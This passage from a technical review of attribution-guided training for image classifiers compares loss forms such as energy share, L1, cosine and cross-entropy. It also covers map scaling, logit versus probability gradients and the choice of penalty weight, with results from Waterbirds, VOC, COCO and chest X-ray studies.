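The masks added almost nothing to the AUC, with or without the separation loss, so the gain in AUC didn't come from agreement with the radiologists. F1 was highest with both losses, but the differences were within the spread between runs. When Shu and colleagues added noise to the test images, the network with both losses and the one with only the separation loss performed almost identically. The separation loss is an odd substitute for a mask, since two conditions can affect the same part of a lung, and maps can be far apart without being in the right place. Because the X-rays all came from one dataset, we also can't tell from this experiment whether either loss removed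 a shortcut.

### When attention tracks influence

Whether a penalty on attention can change what a network uses depends on how well attention reflects that use. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, measured this by removing patches. A ViT accepts any number of tokens, so they could delete a patch instead of painting it grey, and record how much the confidence in the correct class fell. For each image they divided the average fall for patches outside the object's bounding box by the average for patches inside, and calculated a second ratio using the largest fall on each side. They then calculated the same ratios from attention maps and from Grad-CAM, and correlated them with the deletion ratios across about 38,800 ImageNet images.

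They compared three ViTs with the same architecture. One was trained on labels, DINO was trained without labels to match its outputs for different views of an image, and MAE was trained to fill in missing patches. The ranges below cover both ratios and two groups of images: those that all three classified correctly and those that at least one got wrong.

| Network | Attention maps | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
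| Supervised | 0.17 to 0.31 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| DINO | 0.59 to 0.83 | 0.02 to 0.33 |
| MAE | 0.29 to 0.58 | 0.00 to 0.27 |

So in the supervised ViT, attention outside the box is a poor indicator of whether patches there matter, and a penalty would often act on the wrong images. In DINO, attention would be a much better basis for the penalty. Grad-CAM's weak correlations in all three networks are consistent with its last place in Elisha and colleagues' comparison, and they are a reason for caution about CAMAL's high IoU. But deleting single patches is an imperfect test of importance. If twenty patches show the same lake, deleting one barely changes the network's output, so the lake seems unimportant. The correlations were also measured before any guidance, and training directly on attention could further weaken the link between attention and importance, as the value-vector example suggests.

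### Softmax and unstable attention maps

Noisy input gradients make guidance difficult, and attention maps can be unstable too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) measures how much a small change to an image can shift the direction of its map while the prediction stays nearly the same. On the paper's scale, 0 means the direction is unchanged and 2 means it is reversed.

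Attempts to make maps more stable included penalising all input gradients, which amounts to Ross and colleagues' approach without a mask. Training with a very high learning rate had a similar smoothing effect without extra computation. In a ViT trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the sensitivity of plain gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.08 with the penalty and 0.07 with the high learning rate. The sensitivity of rollout rose from 0.12 to 0.30 with the penalty and 0.35 with the high learning rate, while that of gradient-weighted attention stayed between 0.03 and 0.04.

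Mehrpanah and colleagues trace the problem to the softmax. Each row of attention weights must add up to 1, so its entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread, limits how far the row can move. A row that can concentrate on a few tokens can shift to a different few, while rows that must stay close to uniform are all similar. They prove that the largest possible change grows as the lowest attainable entropy falls. The proof covers the worst case among all rows at or above that minimum, so it doesn't show that a network with concentrated attention must be unstable. In the Imagenette experiments, however, the two interventions that made rollout less stable also lowered the average entropy, from 5.26 to about 5.02.

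Guidance on attention also tends to lower its entropy. Attention spread evenly over 196 patches has an entropy of ln 196, or 5.28. If a penalty confines it to a bird that covers 39 of them, the entropy can't exceed ln 39, or 3.66. By this argument, the better the penalty works, the more easily a small change to the image could alter the map, although Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't test networks with a guidance loss. Gradient weighting doesn't reliably solve the problem. In a smaller ViT trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel images, gradient-weighted attention had a sensitivity of 1.01 before any intervention, compared with 0.70 for rollout.

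## Loss forms: outside-only, L1, cross-entropy, energy and cosine

After choosing the map and the mask, the designer must decide which disagreements between them to penalise. Most guidance losses discourage attribution on the lake. They differ more in how they treat attribution inside the mask, especially in whether a map that highlights only the gull's beak scores as well as one that covers the whole gull.

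### The formulas

Let N be the number of cells in the map and |M| the number in the mask. Rao and colleagues first divide the map by its largest value:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i}{\max_j |A_j|}, \qquad \hat A_i^+ = \frac{A_i^+}{\max_j A_j^+}.$$

They compare four losses. The outside-only loss, which they call RRR*, extends Ross and colleagues' squared penalty to any attribution method:

$$L_{\text{out}} = \sum_i (1 - M_i)\,\hat A_i^2.$$

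The L1 loss is the average absolute difference between map and mask:

$$L_{1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|M_i - \hat A_i^+\right|.$$

The per-pixel cross-entropy loss covers only the cells inside the mask:

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_i M_i \log \hat A_i^+.$$

The energy loss is the energy share with a minus sign:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = -\text{EPG}.$$

The name "cross-entropy" can mislead here. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) writes the guidance loss as a general divergence between map and mask and gives L1 and binary cross-entropy as examples. Ordinary binary cross-entropy has a second term, for the cells outside the mask, which Rao's version lacks. Elisha and colleagues use both terms in their log loss, each with its own average and weight, on a map scaled to between 0 and 1:

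$$L_{\log} = -\frac{0.5}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}\log A_i \;-\; \frac{1.2}{N - |M|}\sum_{i \notin M}\log(1 - A_i).$$

RobustViT, the method they built on, uses a squared version of this loss. Chefer and colleagues pull relevance towards 0 outside the mask with a weight of 2 and towards 1 inside it with a weight of 0.3. They had found that networks rely too much on the background more often than they neglect parts of the object. They also worried that the inside term, which pushes every object pixel towards full relevance, would stop the network from focusing on distinctive features.

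Finally, the cosine loss treats map and mask as two long vectors and penalises the angle between them:

$$L_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i A_i M_i}{\|A\|\,\|M\|}.$$

The target doesn't have to be a binary mask. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare a network's map with a target explanation based on domain knowledge.

If an attribution map has no negative values and sums to 1, the attribution outside the mask is exactly 1 − EPG, so an outside-only penalty without the square equals the energy loss plus a constant. The "invariance" objective of Dembinsky and colleagues is a penalty of this kind, applied to a nonnegative, normalised map. Their "alignment" objective matches the normalised map to the normalised mask, so it belongs with L1 and cosine.

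### Three maps on a 3 × 3 grid

Three example attribution maps cover a grid of nine cells, four of which are in the mask. Highlighted cells have the value 1 and the rest 0. Map (a) highlights one mask cell, map (b) highlights all four, and map (c) highlights all four plus one cell outside the mask, the shortcut.

| Measure | (a) One mask cell | (b) Whole mask | (c) Whole mask and shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
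| Energy share (higher is better) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cosine similarity (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Outside-only loss | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L1 loss | 0.33 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Cross-entropy inside the mask | unbounded | 0 | 0 |
| Log loss with both terms | unbounded | 0 | unbounded |

Map (b) is perfect under every loss, but the ranking of the other two maps depends on the loss. The energy and outside-only losses are lower for (a), which contains no shortcut. L1 and cosine are lower for (c), which does contain one, because they penalize the three empty mask cells in (a). Cross-entropy inside the mask does not penalize the shortcut at all, so even a flat map that highlights all nine cells would get a perfect score of 0.

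Precision and recall explain the pattern. Let S be the set of highlighted cells. Precision is the fraction of S that lies in the mask, and recall is the fraction of the mask that S covers. For maps of zeros and ones, the energy share equals precision, and cosine similarity equals the square root of precision times recall. Cross-entropy inside the mask is finite only if recall is 1. The L1 loss is a disguised IoU:

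$$L_1 = \frac{|S \cup M| - |S \cap M|}{N} = \frac{|S \cup M|}{N}\,(1 - \text{IoU}).$$

The cosine and L1 losses are low only when the attribution map fills the mask, while the energy loss is low whenever the attribution stays inside it. Filling the mask makes sense if the concern is a network that recognises birds from a few pixels, but less so when the mask is a bounding box, because the corners of the box usually contain background.

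Losses with separate inside and outside terms let the designer set the balance, but the weights can be misleading because the balance also depends on how each term is averaged. With Chefer's weights and averages over all nine cells, the loss is 0.3 × 3/9 = 0.10 for map (a) and 2 × 1/9 = 0.22 for map (c), so the shortcut is penalized more. Elisha's loss uses logarithms, so comparing the maps under it requires replacing the ones and zeros with 0.9 and 0.1 to keep the logarithms finite. The loss is then 1.00 for map (a) and 0.71 for map (c), even though the outside weight is more than twice the inside weight. This is because each term averages over its own region, and (a) gets three of four mask cells wrong while (c) gets one of five outside cells wrong. In a photograph with a large background, a single shortcut patch would add even less to the loss.

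### The gradient of the energy share

To see how the energy loss changes a map, assume that all attributions are positive and differentiate the energy share with the quotient rule:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{EPG}}{\partial A_i} = \frac{M_i}{\sum_j A_j} - \frac{\sum_j M_j A_j}{\left(\sum_j A_j\right)^2} = \frac{M_i - \text{EPG}}{\sum_j A_j}.$$

Training therefore pushes each mask cell up by (1 − EPG)/ΣA and each outside cell down by EPG/ΣA. In map (c), where the attributions sum to 5, it pushes each mask cell up by 0.04 and the shortcut cell down by 0.16.

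All mask cells get the same push however strong they already are, so the loss has no preference about where in the mask the attribution goes. In map (a), the energy share is 1 and the push on the mask cells is zero. The gradient of the cosine similarity behaves differently:

$$\frac{\partial \cos}{\partial A_i} = \frac{M_i}{\|A\|\,\|M\|} - \cos \cdot \frac{A_i}{\|A\|^2}.$$

In map (a), it is 0 for the highlighted cell and 0.5 for each of the three empty mask cells, so training spreads the attribution until the mask cells are equal.

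The energy loss pushes down faint background cells as hard as strong ones, whereas the outside-only loss, ignoring the scaling, pushes each cell down in proportion to its attribution. We therefore expect the energy loss to remove more of the weak attribution that adds up over a large background.

However, the energy share is only a ratio. If each mask cell in map (c) grows from 1 to 10 while the shortcut stays at 1, the energy share rises from 0.8 to 40/41, or about 0.98, but the shortcut still adds as much to the class score as before.

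### Each loss wins on the metric it resembles

Rao and colleagues compared three ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs from VOC and COCO. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between energy share and F1 for all three networks on both datasets, at the input and at the last layer. It also did so on VOC for B-cos versions of a DenseNet-121 and a small ViT. The L1 loss gave the best trade-off between IoU and F1, with few exceptions. Cross-entropy barely changed the maps, which is unsurprising because a flat map satisfies this loss.

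These rankings follow largely from the formulas. One loss is the energy share and the other is close to IoU, so each did best on the metric it was optimising. The experiments show that the improvement carries over to test images, but they don't establish which kind of map is better. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) reports a similar case, in which an energy objective acts on a gate inside the network instead of an attribution map. The energy inside the target region rose on all three medical datasets, but localisation with thresholded maps did not improve on one of them, a set of lumbar images.

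A more neutral test is to train with boxes and then measure how much attribution falls on the object itself. Rao and colleagues did this with the VOC test images that have exact outlines, computing the fraction of positive attribution inside the box that fell within the outline. The energy loss beat L1 for every network and layer they compared. We would expect this from the gradients, since L1 rewards filling the corners of the box and energy doesn't. But the measure excludes everything outside the box, so a map with 99% of its attribution on distant background would still score 1 if the remaining 1% fell on the object.

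### Loose boxes and few boxes

Annotators often draw boxes carelessly, so Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% and evaluated the networks against the original boxes. Enlargement hardly affected the networks trained with the energy loss, but with L1, both energy share and IoU got steadily worse as the boxes grew.

For example, suppose the mask in the grid grows from four cells to six, while the gull still covers four. A map that highlights exactly the gull keeps its energy share of 1. Its L1 loss rises from 0 to 2/9, or 0.22, and its cosine similarity falls to 0.82, so both losses now reward attribution on the two added cells, which show only lake.

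Rao and colleagues conclude that the energy loss is highly robust to annotation errors, but they tested only boxes that were too large. If the mask covers just two of the gull's four cells, the correct map has an energy share of 0.5, and the loss pushes attribution off half the bird. Ghitu and colleagues saw this asymmetry with gradient penalties, where accuracy suffered most when the region to ignore was too big. However, loose boxes leave any shortcut within the extra margin unpenalised. For the energy loss, it is therefore safer to draw boxes too large than too small, unless the shortcut is right next to the object.

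The energy loss also needs few boxes. With boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images, which is 25 photographs, the energy share of a B-cos network rose by up to 23.0 points while F1 fell by 0.3. IoU rose much less, by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5 points in that case. Boxes on 10% of the images gave about the same results as boxes on all of them. Rao and colleagues raised λ in the runs with fewer boxes to make up for the missing ones. VOC has 20 classes, so 25 photographs is little more than one per class. The network can hardly have learned from them what to ignore for each class, and probably learned a more general tendency to place attribution on objects.

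### An independent reproduction

In a reproducibility study, Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) trained 18 of the original 480 guided configurations, mostly on COCO and only once each. They describe their results as indicative.

The main findings about the energy loss replicated. The energy loss again gave the highest energy shares and placed more attribution on the object than L1 did. It still improved on the unguided baseline when boxes were enlarged by 50%, whereas L1 started to fall below the baseline on both energy share and F1 at 25% enlargement. Training with few boxes also worked, although the gains differed in size from those in the original study.

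The outside-only loss often failed to beat the baseline, or raised the energy share only by lowering F1. Sauter and colleagues could not check the claim that L1 is best for IoU, because the original code did not include the thresholds. Their cross-entropy runs failed with undefined loss values. They don't identify the cause, but the logarithm is a plausible one, since a single mask cell with no positive attribution makes this loss infinite.

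They also point out a bias in the energy share, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of the box. To correct for this, they divide by the square root of the box's area in pixels:

$$L_{\text{energy*}} = 1 - \frac{\text{EPG}}{\sqrt{\text{area}}}.$$

On VOC, this loss gave a higher F1 and a lower energy share than the original energy loss with the same λ, but the correction may not be the reason. Dividing by √area also divides the gradient, by 20 for a 20 × 20 pixel box and by 100 for a 100 × 100 pixel box. The new loss therefore acts like the original with a much smaller λ, especially for large objects, and lowering λ would by itself tend to raise F1 and reduce the energy share.

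They also propose a stricter metric, the fraction of all positive attribution that falls within the object's outline. It equals the energy share multiplied by the on-object fraction that Rao and colleagues measured, so a map scores well only if both are high. On 100 COCO photographs, their best B-cos network had an average energy share of 0.35 but scored only 0.16 on the stricter metric.

With annotations on 8% of the VOC images, a network guided by boxes did better than one guided by exact outlines, which take more work to draw. Sauter and colleagues suggest that the context immediately around an object helps to classify it. A single run can't establish that, but the result fits the idea that the energy loss guides the network to the object within the box even without an outline.

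### Cosine similarity to a teacher's map

Cosine similarity is a more natural choice when the target is itself an attribution map. Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, use it for knowledge distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger teacher. They add a term for the maps:

$$L = L_{\text{distil}} + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{A^T \cdot A^S}{\|A^T\|\,\|A^S\|}\right).$$

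A^T and A^S are the teacher's and student's attribution maps for the class the teacher predicts. The maps come from Grad-CAM in standard networks. In B-cos networks, they are the input-dependent weights W(x), not multiplied by the input.

With this target, the cosine loss rewards the student for copying the shape of the teacher's map, even if that map is sparse, rather than for filling an outline. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this on VOC with two B-cos teachers from Rao's study, one guided towards a high energy share and the other towards a high IoU. All numbers are percentages.

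| Teacher guided towards | Network | Energy share | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy share | Teacher | 75.7 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Energy share | Student, outputs only | 60.1 | 31.6 | 60.1 |
| Energy share | Student, outputs and maps | 71.1 | 24.8 | 67.6 |
| IoU | Teacher | 65.0 | 49.7 | 72.8 |
| IoU | Student, outputs only | 58.9 | 35.7 | 62.7 |
| IoU | Student, outputs and maps | 60.3 | 45.7 | 64.8 |
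| No teacher | Student | 50.0 | 29.0 | 58.0 |

Each student inherited its teacher's strength. The first teacher's student also inherited the teacher's weakness, since copying the maps lowered its IoU from 31.6% to 24.8%. That student's F1 still rose by 7.5 points, so a drop in IoU does not mean that guidance has harmed the classifier.

The extra term helps most when data are scarce. With 50 ImageNet images per class, it raised a ResNet-18 student's accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%, but with the full training set accuracy stayed at 71.8%. The teacher's maps can be computed once and reused for augmented images. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did this in B-cos networks, cropping and flipping each map together with its image, accuracy at 50 images per class still rose from 33.4% to 38.7%.

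For Waterbirds-100, the teacher was a ResNet-50 that Rao and colleagues had guided to rely on the bird. The next table gives student accuracy (%) on the two bird-background combinations missing from the training set.

| Student | Outputs only | Outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5 | 32.2 |
| EfficientNet | 27.5 | 37.8 |
| MobileNet | 22.3 | 36.0 |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1 | 37.0 |

The gains of 10 to 14 points are consistent across architectures, but the students' accuracy on these images was still below 50%. Because the task has two classes, this means their answers matched the background more often than the bird.

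### Pushing two maps apart

A similarity loss can also work in reverse. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks side by side. One predicts the label and the other predicts the confounder, such as the background, and the loss penalises similarity between their Grad-CAM maps:

$$L = L_{\text{class}}(y) + \lambda_c\,L_{\text{class}}(c) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\text{sim}(A^y, A^c).$$

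The method needs a label for the confounder in each image but no masks, because the second network's map serves as the region to avoid.

Medina and colleagues treat the gradient weights in Grad-CAM as constants to save computation. In a ResNet-50, these are the weights of the final linear layer, up to a constant factor, so the penalty can change the activations but not that layer. The similarity term also trains the confounder network, so it can shrink because the confounder's map moves away from the background. Only the confounder's own classification loss discourages this.

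They screened eleven similarity functions and fully tested five. Cosine similarity reaches its minimum of 0 as soon as two nonnegative maps stop overlapping. Negative mean absolute error, the counterpart of L1, reaches its minimum of −1 only if each map is 1 wherever the other is 0. On the 3 × 3 grid, two maps that each highlight a different single cell are ideal under cosine, but their negative mean absolute error is only −2/9. Minimizing it therefore pushes the two maps to cover the whole image between them, which is another form of L1's pressure toward filling.

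The next table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three runs. Spawrious contains generated pictures of dogs, with backgrounds that change between training and test. In CelebA, the label is hair colour and the confounder is gender. GroupDRO, from Sagawa and colleagues, minimises the loss of the worst group and uses no maps. Soft Dice measures overlap, Jensen-Shannon distance compares the maps as probability distributions, and SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure.

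| Training | Waterbirds | Spawrious (hard) | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 23.7 ± 21.1 | 54.9 ± 2.5 | 39.6 ± 2.6 |
| GroupDRO | 86.0 ± 1.2 | 54.4 ± 1.4 | 84.1 ± 0.6 |
| eX2L, mean absolute error | 87.5 ± 0.6 | 66.3 ± 8.7 | 82.6 ± 2.0 |
| eX2L, cosine | 85.7 ± 0.7 | 64.3 ± 13.3 | 84.1 ± 1.6 |
| eX2L, soft Dice | 86.9 ± 0.6 | 54.1 ± 7.8 | 83.3 ± 1.0 |
| eX2L, Jensen-Shannon distance | 85.1 ± 2.3 | 38.0 ± 36.1 | 84.1 ± 1.7 |
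| eX2L, SSIM | 85.1 ± 1.2 | 46.1 ± 11.9 | 80.9 ± 2.7 |

Medina and colleagues conclude that the best similarity function depends on the confounder's shape. They recommend absolute error for backgrounds, which are easy to separate from the object, and softer measures such as cosine for CelebA, where hair colour and gender involve the same part of the image. The idea is sensible, but the data barely support it, because cosine leads absolute error by 1.5 points on CelebA and trails it by 2 on Spawrious, and both gaps are smaller than the standard deviations.

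Sampling matters more than the choice of loss function. The eX2L runs in the table drew training images equally from all groups, as GroupDRO did, while the unguided baseline drew them at random. In the screening runs on Waterbirds, eX2L with cosine reached a lowest-group validation accuracy of 85.7% with equal sampling but only 18.1% with random sampling. The table doesn't include ordinary training with equal sampling, so it can't separate the effect of the similarity loss from that of balanced groups. The evidence for the loss is stronger on Spawrious, where eX2L with absolute error beat GroupDRO by 12 points, though results varied widely between runs. Computing the maps and training the second network nearly doubled the training time.

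### Whether sanity checks favour Grad-CAM

Medina and colleagues chose Grad-CAM over integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values from game theory. They argue that many input-gradient methods act like edge detectors, producing much the same map whatever the network has learned. They cite *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) for this, but that paper's findings were different.

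Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Plain input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation. They didn't test SHAP.

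The results for integrated gradients, gradient times input and Grad-CAM depended on how the maps were compared. With absolute values, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input stayed similar to the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had become random. With signs included, their rank correlation with the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. By SSIM, one of the functions in eX2L, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two failing methods.

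The same paper offers a better argument for Medina's choice. Gradient times input contains the image as a factor, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the image's structure dominates the product even when the gradient is random. eX2L compares two maps of the same image, so gradient-times-input maps could overlap strongly even if the two networks used different evidence, at least once the signs are removed. Plain input gradients don't contain the image as a factor, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

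The tests may also be a poor basis for choosing a map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that their outcome depends on the data. On images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did, so the checks gave no reason to prefer either.

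## The explained score, the scaling of the map and the penalty weight

Two research groups can use the same attribution method and loss form and still train quite different networks. A gradient-based map explains a number that the network computes, and papers differ in which number they use. They also differ in how they rescale the map before comparing it with the mask, and in how they choose the penalty weight λ.

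### Logits, probabilities and log-probabilities

A logit, written z, is a class's raw score before the softmax, and p is the probability that comes out. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out how a probability responds to a logit:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_i} = p_c(\delta_{ic} - p_i),$$

where δ_ic is 1 if i = c and 0 otherwise. For a network with two classes, let p be the probability of "waterbird" and d the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit. The chain rule then gives

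$$\nabla_x p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x d.$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, which makes a squared penalty about 640 times smaller.

This is a serious problem for removing shortcuts, because a network that has learned a shortcut is usually confident on the training images. In Waterbirds-100 the background predicts every training label, so the penalty nearly disappears whether the network uses the lake or the gull. Training can also reduce the penalty by making the network more confident. If p is 0.99 and both logits double, p rises to 0.9999 and the gradient of p becomes about 49 times smaller, although the lake's share of the logit difference hasn't changed. The classification loss falls too, so neither term counteracts this.

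Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the equivalent result for Grad-CAM with any number of classes. Let E_k be the map for the logit of class k before the ReLU. The map for the probability of class c is then

$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k).$$

When p_c is close to 1, every other p_k is close to 0 and the probability map vanishes. In one of Cai's examples, a ResNet-18 assigns a probability close to 1 to the axolotl in a photograph, and the probability map fails to highlight the animal. But the subtraction is useful when p_c is lower. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for the cat's logit also highlights the dog, but the map for the cat's probability doesn't. To keep the logit's map when the map for ln p_c vanishes, Cai explains the sum z_c + ln p_c.

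Logits don't have the vanishing factor, but a penalty on a single logit can fall to zero without any change in the predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by ∇g but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Suppose the waterbird logit is b + l and the landbird logit is −b − l, where b measures evidence from the bird and l evidence from the lake. Subtracting l from both gives b and −b − 2l. The waterbird logit no longer depends on the lake, so a penalty on it is zero, but the difference between the logits is still 2b + 2l, so every prediction stays the same. Cai's sum has the same weakness, because it reduces to the single logit when the network is confident.

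Using the difference between logits closes the loophole because g cancels. Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019) proposed this score for two-class medical images in *GradMask*, arguing that a feature which raises both outputs equally isn't a sign of overfitting. In tests with 64 or 128 training images, their penalty raised the AUC by 0.007 to 0.027 on three datasets and lowered it by 0.028 on a fourth. They didn't report results for a single output, so the tests don't show whether the difference works better than a single output.

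Ross and colleagues' sum of log-probabilities also depends only on differences between logits. With two classes, its gradient is (1 − 2p)∇d, which is largest when the network is confident. The table shows the factor multiplying ∇d for each score.

| Explained score | Factor | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared logit difference | 2d | 0 | 4.4 | 9.2 |
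| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Summed log-probabilities | 1 − 2p | 0 | −0.8 | −0.98 |

Ross and colleagues suspected that jumps near the decision boundary made the predicted class's log-probability slightly less stable than the sum. Judging from the table, another reason may be that the gradient of the single log-probability fades as the predicted class's probability approaches 1. The sum, by contrast, puts no penalty on an image for which the network gives all classes equal probability.

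*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared the logit-difference penalty with the summed log-probability penalty on chest X-rays. In the training data, the diagnosis correlated with the hospital in one task and with the direction of the X-ray in another. Both correlations were reversed in the test data. The numbers are AUCs over ten runs, where 0.5 is chance level.

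| Training | Hospital shortcut | X-ray direction shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 0.70 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.03 |
| Logit difference | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.06 |
| Summed log-probabilities | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 0.21 ± 0.04 |

The logit difference did better on both tasks, but the penalty also differed. GradMask penalises the length of the masked gradient, while Ross's loss penalises the squared length, which pushes more weakly as the gradient gets small. Viviano and colleagues also searched the same range of λ for both losses, from 0.0001 to 10, although Ross and colleagues had mostly used 1,000. Too small a λ could explain why the summed score matched the baseline on the second task, but not why it did worse than the baseline on the first.

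Work on explaining trained networks gives contradictory advice on whether to explain logits or probabilities. Lerma and Lucas recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because the gradient of the probability can vanish, and probabilities for integrated gradients, because the gradients earlier on the path needn't vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports the reverse: methods in the Grad-CAM family do better on probabilities, and integration methods do better on logits. For a penalty, the logit difference seems the safest choice, because its gradient doesn't vanish and it doesn't allow the shift by g.

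### Dividing by the maximum

Training can lower an unscaled gradient penalty by shrinking every gradient. If all the logits halve, their gradients halve and a squared penalty on the logit difference falls to a quarter. The predicted class stays the same and only the confidence drops. A prediction with p = 0.99 falls to 0.91, and its classification loss rises from 0.01 to 0.10. The model still relies on the lake as much as before, relative to the gull. Heo and colleagues saw something similar on DecoyMNIST, where the gradient penalty shrank the gradients on both the decoy and the digit.

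Dividing the map by its largest value stops the model from lowering the penalty by shrinking every attribution equally. If the gull has an attribution of 2 and the lake 1, shrinking both tenfold lowers the unscaled outside-only penalty from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the scaled penalty at (1/2)² = 0.25.

Dividing the map by its largest value can strengthen the shortcut when that value lies in the shortcut. Suppose two lake cells have attributions of 4 and 2, and the gull has 1. After division, the lake cells are 1 and 0.5, and the outside-only loss is 1.25. If the stronger lake cell grows from 4 to 8, the weaker one becomes 0.25 after division and the loss falls to 1.06. Gradient descent would therefore strengthen the shortcut's main cell. The programmer can prevent this by treating the maximum as a constant during differentiation, but then the gradient again pushes the whole map to shrink. The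 energy loss divides by the sum of the positive attributions and never pushes an outside cell up. This difference may partly explain why the outside-only loss often failed to beat the baseline in Sauter and colleagues' reproduction.

Dividing the map by its maximum also cancels any positive factor that multiplies the whole map, including p(1 − p), so in a two-class network the probability and the logit difference give the same scaled map. The cancellation fails only when the factor is too small for the computer to represent accurately. This presumably happened with Cai's axolotl, whose probability exceeded 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, since Cai also normalises the maps.

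### Why a threshold blocks the gradient

Some losses first turn the map into zeros and ones. For example, if four cells have attributions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, keeping the top half gives (1, 1, 0, 0). If the mask is (1, 0, 1, 0), one of the two kept cells, the second, lies outside it. Lowering that cell from 0.7 to 0.5 is an improvement, but the binary map and the loss stay the same. The loss jumps when the second cell drops below the third, and its derivative is zero everywhere else, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

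This error is easy to miss. In common software the thresholded term acts as a constant added to the classification loss, so training runs without an error message and produces an unguided network. Rao and colleagues give differentiability as one advantage of the energy share over IoU, which needs a threshold. Designers who want to concentrate on the strongest cells have several ways to keep a gradient:

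- They can keep the original values of the cells above the threshold and set only the others to zero.
- They can replace the step with a steep but smooth curve, such as a sigmoid.
- They can use a straight-through estimator, which applies the step in the forward pass and pretends in the backward pass that it was a smooth function.

### Setting the penalty weight

The size of the penalty weight λ means little without the exact formula of the loss. Rao and colleagues tried three values of λ for each loss on VOC and COCO.

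| Loss | Values of λ |
|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 |
| L1 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 |
| Cross-entropy inside the mask | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 |
| Outside-only | 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00005 |

The penalty weights for the energy loss are 100 times those for the outside-only loss, mainly because the outside-only loss is a sum over pixels. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If 40,000 background pixels each have a scaled attribution of 0.1, the outside-only loss is 400, but the same pixels add only 0.08 to the L1 loss, which is an average. If the outside-only loss were also averaged, weights of 0.25 to 2.5 would produce the same training.

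The number of masks matters in the same way. With boxes on only 1% of the images, the guidance loss averaged over all images is about a hundredth as large, so Rao and colleagues multiplied the energy weights by 100. Training then becomes uneven, because with random sampling about half of their batches of 64 would contain no annotated image, while in the others one or two annotated images would have a very strong effect on the update.

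Ross and colleagues choose λ so that the two terms of the objective are similar in size at the start of training. If the classification loss is 0.7 and the unweighted penalty is 0.0007, λ should be about 1,000. This rule needs no test data, but its result depends on how the designer writes the loss. The energy loss can be written as −EPG or 1 − EPG, which have identical gradients. At an energy share of 0.9, their sizes are 0.9 and 0.1, so the rule would give weights that differ ninefold for the same training problem. Comparing the sizes of the two terms' gradients with respect to the network's weights would avoid this.

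Most researchers instead try several weights and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, so the choice depends heavily on the validation data. Suppose a network that uses the background gets 99% on validation images with the shortcut, and one that uses the bird gets 90%. The best λ then appears to be zero. If the background doesn't predict the bird in the validation images, as in the balanced Waterbirds split, the same procedure finds a useful λ. Viviano and colleagues tuned on validation images with the same reversed correlation as the test images, and Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on the shortcut-randomised test split. Their results show what guidance can achieve with a well-chosen weight, but someone facing an unknown shortcut should expect less.

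One compromise is to limit how much accuracy can be lost. Rao and colleagues chose each network for their illustrations by taking the one with the highest energy share among those that lost at most five points of F1. This needs only ordinary validation data, but it selects for the appearance of the map.

### Seven scores on chest X-rays

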